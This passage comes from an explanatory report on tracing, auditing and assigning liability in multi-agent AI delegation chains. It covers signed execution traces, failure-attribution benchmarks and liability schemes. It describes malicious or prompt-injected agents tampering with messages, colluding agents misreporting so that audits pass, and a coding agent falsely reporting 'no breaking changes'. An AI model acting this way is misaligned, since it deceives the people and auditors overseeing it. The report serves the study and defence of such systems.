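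Software engineers often attach a trace identifier to a request and copy it to every call that the request triggers. This records which call caused which, but authority can follow a different path. A retry or a sub-agent at another company may start a new trace while still acting under the original permission. A session number has the same weakness and also cannot show that one agent's session descends from another's.

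### Delegation-observability

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if its records let somebody reconstruct everything that agents did under any given delegation, without guessing from the times of events. This must include whatever sub-agents did under further delegations, and it must work even when tasks overlap, agents retry or several agents cooperate. They derive four requirements:

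- Every event carries the identifier of the delegation that authorised it.
- The records keep authority separate from cause and effect, so one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can include several delegations.
- Each delegation names the one it came from, so an investigator can follow a task down through all its sub-agents.
- Different systems use the same words for the same actions, such as "read", "write" and "share".

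In their design, a gateway between the agents and their tools writes these records. It issues the identifiers itself and ties each one to an authenticated person or service, because an agent that could write its own identifier could attribute its actions to someone else's task. If an event arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unknown, so that a missing record can be told apart from an action nobody delegated. Because the gateway does not store prompts or document contents, its records can show that C paid under the delegation for invoice 45, but not what B's order told C to do.

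Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to test how well ordinary logs perform. Between 60% and 80% of events carried a trace identifier. In a workflow with many parallel reads, grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of the events in the median delegation, and the median delegation was scattered over 35 unconnected pieces. In a workflow with many retries, it recovered 4%, and the median delegation was scattered over 55 pieces.

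Grouping events that happened close together recovered all the events of the median delegation. But this measure does not penalise including events from other people's tasks, so putting every event into one group would also score perfectly. In a workflow where agents delegated to sub-agents, at least one of the ordinary methods left more than 10,000 possible groupings.

The gateway's records gave a perfect reconstruction, but only because the design guarantees one for every event that passes through the gateway. About 80% of tool calls did so in the simulation. The overhead measurements are more useful. In a small trial with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls, so a firm has little technical reason not to record them.

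One firm can run such a gateway for its own agents. When a chain crosses several organisations, each would have to run its own gateway, pass on the others' identifiers and trust the others' records.

### A trace that every agent signs

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the verified execution trace, a record designed for chains whose members do not trust one another.

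The user starts by giving the request an identifier, a deadline and a list of the agents that may work on it, and then signs all of this. Each agent does the part of the work it can, chooses the next agent and writes a message:

$$m_i = \big(\text{ID},\ t_i,\ i,\ D,\ A_i,\ A_{i+1},\ \text{result}_i,\ \text{rest}_i,\ P,\ H(m_{i-1})\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time, $i$ the step number, $D$ the deadline, $A_i$ the sender, $A_{i+1}$ the recipient and $P$ the list of permitted agents. The message also contains the agent's own result and the work that remains. The last entry, $H(m_{i-1})$, is a digest of the previous message. If somebody later altered the order B sent to C, its digest would no longer match the one C signed.

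The agent signs its message and sends it on with all the earlier ones. Before starting work, the recipient checks that:

- every signature is valid and every digest matches the message before it
- the message names the right sender and recipient, and both are on the user's list
- the identifier, deadline and list are the same as in the message the user signed
- the deadline has not passed and the step number is correct
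- it has not already accepted this step of this task, which stops anyone from replaying an old message

If any check fails, the recipient refuses the work. The last agent returns the result to the user with the whole trace. Agents can save time by checking only the latest signature, but Laws and colleagues recommend checking them all, because checking signatures takes much less time than running the language models.

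As a side effect, every agent receives the user's original request, so B does not have to rely on A's paraphrase. The list of permitted agents stops an honest agent from accepting work outside the list, but the user has to write it in advance. If C finds a new delegate through the delegate's agent card halfway through the task, the user cannot have listed it.

### Checking the signatures and reading the messages

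Afterwards, the user can give the trace to an auditor, who repeats the checks for the entire chain and can ask each agent for its own copies. If the auditor finds two different messages that C signed for the same step of the same task, C must have broken the protocol, since an honest agent signs only one.

Sometimes the evidence narrows the blame only to two agents. If B complains that A's message had an invalid signature, either A sent a bad message or B is lying. The auditor cannot tell which, so it names both. When a task misses its deadline, the auditor finds the longest valid trace and names the last sender and the agent that should have acted next. Laws and colleagues prove that at least one of the two is malicious, provided that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents leave each other enough time to respond.

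A message can pass all these checks and still contain a false answer, so the auditor also uses a language model. Ordinary software first summarizes each step as the task the agent received, the part it kept, its result and the work it passed on, then adds the number of hops and the total time. The model uses this summary to label one agent as malicious and give a reason.

Laws and colleagues tested the system on HiddenBench, a set of problems in which each agent holds only part of the information needed for the answer. Teams of four agents worked on 20 problems, five times each, with one agent chosen at random to be malicious. When a task reached that agent, it could do considerable harm:

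| Kind of attack | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Against correctness | The team failed every task that it would otherwise have solved. |
| Against speed and cost | The models had to read 7.7 times as much text, and tasks took 3.2 times as long. |
| Against confidentiality | The malicious agent obtained 94% of the relevant past tasks in another agent's memory. |

The worst figure for speed and the worst figure for cost come from different attacks. Other attacks on correctness did less damage, and the least effective spoiled 43% of tasks.

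Averaged over 13 attacks, the auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent 98% of the time. In four of the attacks, the malicious agent altered something another party had signed. The recipients' checks caught all of these attacks while the task was still running, but the list contained two agents each time. The language model handled the other nine attacks and named the right agent 97% of the time on average. It did worst, at 83%, on an attack in which the malicious agent corrupted an intermediate result.

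These figures measure how well the auditor finds the culprit once somebody knows there is one. The prompt stated that exactly one agent was malicious and required the language model to choose an agent even if none was obviously guilty. It would therefore accuse an agent even after an honest run, and Laws and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. They expect users to call the auditor only when they already suspect a problem, such as a wrong answer or an unusually large bill. This is reasonable for a wrong payment, but a user may never notice a leak.

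The instructions also made a large difference. On seven of the attacks, the model named the right agent 96% of the time when Laws and colleagues described an attacker's possible goals in the prompt, but only 64% when they used a prompt designed to find ordinary mistakes.

### When malicious agents cooperate

Laws and colleagues allow for several malicious agents but assume they do not collude. Colluding agents could agree to misreport what passed between them, though they still could not forge an honest agent's signature. For example, B could sign a correct order to C but privately tell C to pay a different account, and C could then sign a statement that it had paid as ordered. The trace would pass every signature check, and a language model reading it would find nothing wrong.

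Honest agents limit what colluders can hide. Suppose B sends work to an honest agent X, dislikes the result, and then signs a new message that sends the same work straight to C. X still has B's first message, so if the auditor asks every permitted agent for its copies, the auditor can catch B by comparing the two messages. If X is also colluding, no such evidence remains.

Colluders could also make an honest agent look guilty. Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could resolve cases with two suspects, because a malicious agent will appear in them repeatedly. However, if three colluders each falsely reject a message from B, B appears in all three cases and each colluder in only one.

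It's hard to say how safe the assumption is. Separate companies have little reason to conspire over one invoice, but one company may run several agents in a chain under different names. Agents may also act together without an agreement between their operators. Laws and colleagues count a prompt-injected agent as malicious, and a single poisoned invoice could divert both B and C.

### What a signature leaves open

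Suppose C signs the message "I paid the supplier 4,000 euros." C's signature, like B's on a summary, shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, provided C's key is secure and belongs to C. The digest of B's order also proves that C signed after B wrote that order.

None of this proves that the supplier received any money. A time that C writes in its message is also only C's claim, although the digests still fix the order of events. Laws and colleagues' trace records what each agent signed about its actions, although they describe it as a record of every action the system takes.

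Better evidence has to come from somebody else. In the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, each service records the requests it receives as it sees them, regardless of what the agent reports. The bank's record would then contradict C if C had invented the payment. They also add two optional kinds of evidence:

- Remote attestation provides evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when it produced a record. It could show that C's approved program wrote the statement, but the program could still be mistaken.
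- A transparency log is a register to which people can only add. It issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or show two auditors different histories. It preserves a false statement just as faithfully as a true one.

A complete set of valid records also does not prove that nothing else happened. If C emailed the firm's contracts to an outsider and recorded only the payment, the trace would look normal. Mishra and Sharad point out that missing records are informative only if a firm forces all its agents' calls through the gateway. In that case, a tool that was in use but produced no records is suspicious. The user's firm cannot force C's calls through a gateway, because C belongs to the payment company.

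Comparing independent records can still expose some omissions. A payment in the bank's records with no matching order from B would be a clear warning. A leak leaves no such mismatch unless the system that sent or received the data also kept a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their architecture does not help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the operators collude.

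### Records that reveal too much

An outsider who can rebuild the chain from a record can also read the companies' business in it. In the signed trace by Laws and colleagues, each agent receives every earlier message, so C would see the user's original request and everything A and B wrote, which might include prices, customer data or the reason for the payment. Sharing these messages would also undo the safeguard of giving C only the fixed fields of an order, which keeps other agents' work from influencing C.

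Even without the contents, the list of agents reveals B's suppliers to B's customers. If every service shares an identifier, those services can link a person's activities. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing the instructions they gave an agent. The instructions might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

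Kühlewind and Birkholz propose several ways to disclose less, each of which makes the chain harder to rebuild:

| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only a digest of a message and keep the text privately | Prompts, orders and customer data | The auditor has to obtain the text from somebody who kept it. |
| Encrypt the record for one named auditor | The record, from everybody else | Other investigators cannot use it. |
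| Use a different identifier with each service | The link between one person's activities | Services cannot match their records by themselves. |
| Replace the list of earlier agents with a code at the company's boundary | The names of suppliers and colleagues | Only the company that issued the code can say whom it stands for. |

A bare digest of a predictable message such as "pay 4,000 euros" hides very little, because anyone can compute the digests of all likely messages and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the message before computing the digest solves this, but the log entry still reveals that some interaction took place at a certain time.

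These remedies could work quite well for the invoice. The firm would see a code in place of C's suppliers, and an auditor whom both companies accept could ask for the names after a dispute. The auditor could use the published digests to check that nobody had rewritten the messages in the meantime. But if the payment company has deleted the messages or refuses to hand them over, the digests prove only that some message existed, so the companies would need to agree in advance how long to keep the contents and who may see them.

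### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Records from different companies fit together only if the companies use a common format. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to prepare a working group on the subject. The other proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The IETF took up the subject again at its November meeting in San Francisco. The session's agenda set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a draft charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Flanagan confirms that the session took place. Such a session cannot create a working group, because the IETF's steering group must first approve a charter. The architecture is still an individual draft, like the seven drafts on narrowing and recording permissions. Version 01 of the architecture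 is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part in the chain. A shared identifier and a reference to the previous event travel with every request, so an auditor can join the records afterwards. There are four types:

- Interaction records contain what the user asked for, approved or refused, and what agents said to one another.
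- Action records contain what a tool or service did.
- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in permission, such as an approval, a withdrawal or an expiry.

In the example with two invoices, an action record would tie the 10:03 payment to one invoice. If that was invoice 45, an authorisation transition record would show that the approval had ended a minute earlier.

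The draft stores records separately from the agents they cover, because an agent's own account would not convince a third party. It also allows each agent's operator to run its own store, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operator. The records are for use after the event, and the draft does not cover stopping a bad payment in progress.

Much of the design builds on existing standards, including OAuth for permissions. The draft's field names are still placeholders, and it lists the record formats and the method of passing along the shared identifier as possible further work. In a comment on the proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains where some hops use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. An API key is a fixed password for a program. If the bank accepted an API key from C with no shared identifier attached, it would have an accurate record of the payment but no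 way to connect the payment to the user's request.

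## Finding which agent caused a failure

A complete record shows what every agent did, but not which step caused the failure. Someone still has to apply a rule to pick that step, and reasonable rules can identify different agents as the cause.

Take an invoice for 7,000 euros, which is over the firm's limit of 5,000 euros per payment. In this version of the example, C's job includes checking every order against the limit. The record looks like this:

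| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Sent B the invoice and the limit, but misspelled the supplier's name |
| 2 | B | Corrected the name from the supplier list, then ordered C to pay 7,000 euros and left out the limit |
| 3 | C | Asked T for the transfer without noticing that the order stated no limit |
| 4 | T | Paid 7,000 euros |

### Three rules, three agents

One rule is to pick the first mistake. Here that is A's misspelling, which B corrected and which did not affect the amount. The rule is easy to apply, but it can pick an error that did no harm.

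Another rule is to pick a step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Correcting the name would not have prevented it. If B had applied the limit, it would not have sent the order, and if C had noticed that the limit was missing, it would have refused to pay. Both steps qualify, and researchers usually pick the earliest, which is B's.

The cause can also be defined as the last missed chance of recovery. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it at the earliest step where failure becomes inevitable, and does not count an upstream mistake while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later lets it through, the cause is the verifier's step. In the invoice example, the cause is C's step.

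This answer depends on job descriptions that may not be in the record. If C only had to carry out B's orders faithfully, as in the original example, the cause would be B's step. If B also compares the bank statement with its orders every evening and could still recall the payment, B's check that evening would be the last missed chance.

Knowing both where the error entered and which check failed helps prevent a repeat. If a firm repairs only B, its payment agent will still overlook missing limits.

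Some studies of agent failures look for the earliest mistake whose correction would reverse the failure, some look for mistakes that set off further errors, and some list every error in a run (*DCFA*, 2026). Scores from studies with different targets are not comparable.

### When two errors would each have been enough

Suppose instead that B orders a payment of 4,900 euros to an account that is not on the supplier list, and C adds a zero and sends 49,000. Correcting only B's error still leaves the payment over the limit, and correcting only C's still sends the money to an unlisted account. Neither correction alone prevents the failure, so under a rule that counts an error as the cause only if correcting it would have prevented the failure, there is no cause.

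The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, that deals with such cases. Let $b$ and $c$ be 1 if B and C made their errors and 0 if they did not. The payment breaks the firm's rules ($F = 1$) if either error occurs:

$$F = b \vee c.$$

In the actual run both are 1, so changing $b$ to 0 leaves $F$ at 1. Halpern and Pearl allow the test in a hypothetical situation where something else is also different. If $c$ is 0, then $F = b$, so changing $b$ to 0 prevents the failure. They also require that the failure still happen when $c$ is 0 and $b$ stays at 1, which it does. B's error is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is C's.

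Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the test can hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The cause is then the two errors together, and each is part of it. Under either version, B's error still counts despite C's, and C's still counts despite B's.

In the case of the missing limit, the failure needed both errors, so $F = b \wedge c$. Changing either one prevents the failure, so both are again causes, and this definition of causation gives no way to choose between them. Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the given error would prevent the failure. B and C each score 1 in the case of the missing limit and 1/2 in the case of the wrong account.

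Finding which agent caused a failure requires knowing what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An investigator can often work that out from the code of an ordinary program, but with a language model they have to judge from the record or run the task again.

### Who&When and the decisive error

Automatically identifying which agent caused a failure became a defined research problem with Who&When, a benchmark from May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required steps such as searching the web. People designed the teams in 58 of the runs, and a program assembled them in the other 126. Experts read each log and marked one agent and one step as the cause.

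Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, recount the benchmark's definition of a decisive error, which is a step where replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run that follows from correcting step $t$, the target is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds} \,\}.$$

Under this rule, B caused the failure in the case of the missing limit, and no agent caused it in the case of the wrong account. The experts applied the rule by judgement rather than by correcting the step and running the task again.

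The original methods gave a language model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare them with later methods, including CHIEF, from early 2026, and their own, EMFA. The table shows how often each found the right agent and the right step:

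| Method | Designed teams: agent | Designed teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Best original method for each column | 48.3% | 6.9% | 59.5% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the assembled teams, the original methods found the step that caused the failure slightly less often than guessing would. The agent is easier to identify than the step because the same agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

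EMFA first finds the step where the failure became visible. It then identifies which earlier steps each step took information from and follows those links backwards to separate the origin of an error from steps that only passed it on. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These searches produce at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Removing the loop search lowered step accuracy on the assembled teams from 50.0% to 33.3%.

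Those EMFA results used GPT-4o, an old model, so the improvement came from the method. Newer models have reached similar scores with a plain prompt. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the logs of the 126 assembled teams, with long steps cut short. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 45.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests.

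Another approach examines a language model's internal representations as it reads the log. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the representation of the faulty step usually looks much like those of other steps. They trained a small network on about 2,500 successful and failed runs to bring out the difference. It beat the best competing method in their comparison by 9.2 percentage points on the designed teams and 5.7 on the assembled ones.

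### When the experts disagree

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the expert's label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

They found three reasons for the uncertainty, and some cases had more than one:

- In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own fatal error.
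- In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the step the experts had marked.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats such disagreement as part of the problem. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs. Three experts independently examined every step of each run, marked any they thought had contributed to the failure, and explained why and what the agent should have done.

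Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The experts disagree partly because they expect different strategies. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first would consider its decision to write code a mistake, but another may consider it a reasonable start. Some of the disagreement could also come from one expert marking more steps than the others.

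MP-Bench keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by how many experts chose each. If all three experts marked B's omission and two marked C's missed check, the omission would rank first and the missed check second. This is useful to a developer, who can fix both.

In and colleagues tested each model by running it three times and combining its answers into a ranking of the same kind. They scored the match from 0 to 1, with most weight on the steps that the experts agreed about. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on designed teams and 0.79 on assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combinations of models from different companies scored up to 0.50 and 0.82.

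In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed poor at finding which agent caused a failure mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but giving partial credit also raises scores. The models have improved too, since newer ones do far better on the old Who&When labels.

*ASCon* (2026) also allows for more than one culprit, defining the answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. This would fit the wrong-account case, where B and C each made an error that was enough to make the payment go wrong.

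### What each agent had in front of it

Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. Suppose the 5,000-euro limit is in B's standing instructions instead of A's message. From a log of outputs, an investigator can see that B's order contains no limit, but can't tell whether B failed to apply the limit or somebody at the firm had deleted it from the instructions.

Chen and colleagues estimate that this kind of gap makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full input to each step, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. It also includes metadata about the agents and the design of the system. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 failures:

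| System | Type | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | A program assembles a team for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed team | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | One agent repairs software with tools | 44 |

Three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. MP-Bench's experts disagreed more, but some of the difference may come from their instructions, which gave them no shared rule and let them mark as many steps as they liked.

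The best method that only read the record was an agent that could look up individual steps as needed. Running on GPT-4o, it found the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3% when it was given the correct answer to the original task, or whether the software had passed its tests. Without that information, it scored 59.1% and 26.1%.

When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and metadata, accuracy fell to about 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. With the full record, step accuracy was 30%, so the method still chose the wrong step in more than two-thirds of failures. They report an improvement of up to 76% from full records, but that figure is the 13-percentage-point gain in step accuracy relative to the original 17%.

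Early errors can be harder to find. In Magentic-One, the method located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. If an orchestrator splits a task badly at the start, the effects may not be visible until much later. This is a problem for delegation chains, where a request can lose a condition in its first handoff but cause no failure until it reaches the bank.

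An investigator at the user's firm would have the full inputs to A and B but not to C. The signed trace from Laws and colleagues would supply the messages between agents, but not C's standing instructions or memory. Their auditor's 98% result was for an easier task, in which there was exactly one malicious agent to find. An ordinary failure may involve several mistakes and no malicious agent.

### Running the task again

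Reading a record cannot establish that correcting a step would have prevented the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such claims must be tested. An investigator restores the system to a point during the run, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agents continue. For the missing limit, the investigator could add the limit to B's order and see whether C refuses to pay.

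TraceElephant includes the software needed for such tests. In the version Chen and colleagues tried, a model proposes up to three faulty steps. The system replays the run up to each of these steps, steers the agent away from the suspected error, and checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%.

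The method stops before the task ends, so it tests whether behaviour improves locally, not whether the failure disappears. Chen and colleagues chose this test because many failures came from flaws in a system's design, which one correction might not overcome.

DoVer, the method from Ma and colleagues, divides a failed run into separate attempts and proposes a cause for each. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions and continues the run to the end. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It also confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed causes, depending on the tasks.

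A successful repair shows that the change was enough to fix the run, but other changes might have fixed it too. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each fix the same failed run, just as correcting either B or C would have stopped the 7,000-euro payment. An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck, so the investigator needs to rerun the task without edits for comparison.

Restoring the system exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

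The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed it, because the final results were always the same. When another company hosts the model, exact repetition may be impossible. The investigator would then have to run the edited and unedited versions many times and compare how often each fails.

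Replay can also produce failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. This avoids relying on experts' opinions about the cause. But inserted errors may differ from natural ones, and a run with one inserted error cannot represent a failure that two agents caused independently.

It is easier to tell whether the fault lay with the agent or with the task it received. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests in a closed environment before deciding. On software tasks, the judge's best version agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 compared with 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

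Rerunning a task is seldom possible when its agents belong to different organisations. The firm would need the payment company to restore C's model, instructions, memory and tools as they were during the original run. A2A hides all of these from the firm, and the provider may have replaced the model since. The rerun would also need a simulated bank, because repeating the real task would send another 7,000 euros. The payment company could do the rerun itself, but it has an interest in finding that B was at fault.

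The firm can still rerun its own part of the chain to see how often B leaves out the limit. If the payment company offers a test account, the firm could also send C a hundred orders without limits and count the refusals. If C refused 97 of them, its missed check was probably a rare lapse, but if it refused only three, it hardly checks limits at all.

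## Who answers for the outcome

The firm may never learn whether B or C caused the 7,000-euro payment, but it can still get its money back if somebody agreed before the task began to answer for the outcome. Similarly, a builder who takes on a whole house has to repair a leaking roof whichever subcontractor laid the tiles, so the owner doesn't have to find out which one did.

This matters most when the chain is hidden. The firm would need logs, instructions and perhaps a rerun from companies it has never dealt with to prove that a particular agent caused the loss. If it can claim from a party that answers for everything below it, the firm only has to show what it ordered and what it got. That party then has to find the cause. It has better access to the records and a reason to look, because it wants to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

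The firm still has to show that the mistake was not its own. B ordered a payment of 7,000 euros and left out the limit. The payment company has to pay if it promised to check every order against the firm's limit, but it owes nothing if it promised only to carry out orders. The contract and the signed order are enough to decide this, so nobody has to examine a language model.

### A point where liability stops

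Under ordinary contracts, a loss moves along the chain one link at a time, and it gets stuck wherever a company is bankrupt or has capped its liability. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a long chain can leave nobody accountable, and that a user cannot reasonably audit agents many hops away. They propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

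- take on full liability for everything that happens below it, which in effect insures the user against failures by sub-agents
- stop, and ask the human principal for fresh authority

They call the liability "non-transitive", so the agent cannot tell the user to claim from somebody further down the chain. Presumably the agent's operator can still try to recover the money from the agent's delegates.

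In the invoice chain, a firebreak at B would achieve little because the firm runs both A and B and would be insuring itself. The first useful place for one is C, which belongs to the payment company. Suppose C receives an order for 4,900 euros and plans to delegate the search for the cheapest transfer route to D, an agent it found that morning.

If C accepts liability and D sends the money to the wrong account, the payment company has to repay the firm, even if the firm doesn't know that D exists. If C does not accept liability, C stops and tells the user that it wants to hand D a payment of 4,900 euros. The user can approve, refuse, or tell C to go straight to the bank. The proposal leaves open who bears the loss if the user approves and D then fails. The contract would have to settle that, or C could push the risk back onto the user by asking for approval.

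Asking too often also defeats the purpose, because a user who gets fifty such requests a day will probably approve them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue. They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", a person who has no real control but is there to take the blame. They would interrupt the user mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, with stricter firebreaks before irreversible steps, such as a financial trade, than before reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

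### Who stands behind an agent that owns nothing

An agent has no property, and nobody can sue it. When an agent "takes on" liability, its operator bears that liability, and the promise is worth only what the operator can pay. Suppose C's operator has 10,000 euros in the bank and handles a thousand payments a day, averaging 4,000 euros each. It could repay two average payments, but if an update made C misread account numbers for a morning, hundreds of customers would claim at once.

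Somebody else can put up the money, either through insurance or through the deposit that Tomašev and colleagues would require from delegates. A delegator who challenges the work must match the deposit, and a panel of people or AI agents decides any dispute that software cannot. This requirement discourages frivolous complaints, but it could also deter a small customer with a valid one.

The firm can also limit its possible losses. Under AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, a principal signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a stated amount. A mandate for 4,900 euros caps the loss from a wrong payment, though not the harm from a leaked contract. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 has no built-in way to hold money back until the work passes a check, or to reclaim it afterwards.

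The company at the firebreak must then decide what to charge. Its expected cost per payment is roughly

$$p \times L \times (1 - r),$$

where $p$ is the chance that something below it fails, $L$ is the average loss and $r$ is the share of the loss it expects to recover from its delegates. With an average loss of 4,000 euros, half of it recoverable, a failure rate of 1% costs 20 euros per payment and a rate of 10% costs 200 euros. Few firms would pay 200 euros to settle a 4,000-euro invoice.

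The price therefore depends on evidence as well as on the true failure rate. Five hops at 98% each guarantee only 90% for the chain, so a cautious company that knows nothing else would charge for a 10% failure rate even if the true rate were 2%. Records of how the agents perform together could lower the price, which may be the strongest commercial reason to collect them.

To decide how much money to keep in reserve, the company needs to know how failures cluster as well as the average. If most of the delegates run on the same model, years without a loss could be followed by thousands of losses in one day.

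### A separate obligation at every hop

A different design keeps every link responsible for its own part. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a neutral service that decides whether an agent did what it agreed to do, who was at fault and what should happen to the money. The parties first sign an obligation that sets out the task, the forbidden actions, the fee and the evidence they will accept.

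When B subcontracts to C, both sign a new obligation, and B does so under the authority of the obligation it already holds. The linked obligations form a chain that an investigator can follow. Each obligation gets its own verdict, which goes into the agent's reliability record. B's record also reflects whom it chose as a delegate and on what terms, so B has a reason to choose carefully even if its own work is faultless.

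In one of the paper's examples, a logistics agent is authorized to book freight up to a fee ceiling. It delegates the search to a broker's agent, which delegates the booking to a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent commits to a port slot that costs more than the ceiling, and nobody can cancel it. The port did nothing wrong, so no ordinary refund procedure applies. With signed obligations, an investigator could trace who was at fault. If the ceiling is in the broker's obligation but not the carrier's, the broker failed to pass it on. If it is in both, the carrier violated it.

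RAILS also grades evidence, from an agent's own word (lowest) to a machine-checkable proof (highest), and each obligation sets a minimum grade. In another example, a coding agent fixes a bug for $1,500 but adds a software library that its obligation forbids. It reports "no breaking changes", and a language-model judge accepts this claim. The service gives the verdict no weight because it was based partly on the agent's own word. A simple software check finds the library. The service then releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 for the repair and holds the agent's $500 deposit until the appeal period ends.

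De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that no payment decision can rest on evidence below the minimum grade, and they acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions. The proof assumes that every checker honestly declares what evidence it used, and it does not show that the verdicts are correct. The rule for combining verdicts also seems incomplete. The default is a weighted majority, but in the coding example four of the five remaining checks passed the work, and the one failure was still enough for a ruling that the agent had broken the rules. There must be another rule about which checks count towards which question.

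Unlike a firebreak, RAILS requires a finding of fault before anyone pays. It holds no money itself and instead instructs a bank or an escrow service. If B's operator is insolvent, the firm gets no refund, even if the verdict is accurate.

Part of the design would still be useful to a company pricing a firebreak. RAILS scores each obligation on six things:

- how much authority the agent has
- how much money is at stake
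- how ambiguous the task is
- whether the agent's actions are reversible
- the agent's record
- how sensitive the field is

The score places the obligation in one of four bands. The lowest needs one automatic check and no deposit, and the highest needs a human arbiter and a deposit for the full amount. The band could help a company decide which jobs to refuse, but it does not give a price, because the score is not a probability and each operator chooses its own weights and band limits.

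### Dividing responsibility by formula

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, divides responsibility in proportions that depend on how much authority each party handed over. Every hop has a delegation degree $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0, the delegate only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without any review. In a chain of $k$ delegates, the share of delegate $j$ is

$$w_j = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_j\,(1 - \alpha_{j+1}) \quad \text{for } j < k, \qquad w_k = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_k.$$

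Each delegate answers for the authority it received and did not pass on. The last delegate passes nothing on, so it answers for everything it received.

Suppose the user hands 80% of the authority to A, A hands half of what it received to B, and B hands 90% of that to C. The chain then loses 4,900 euros:

| Party | Share | Part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
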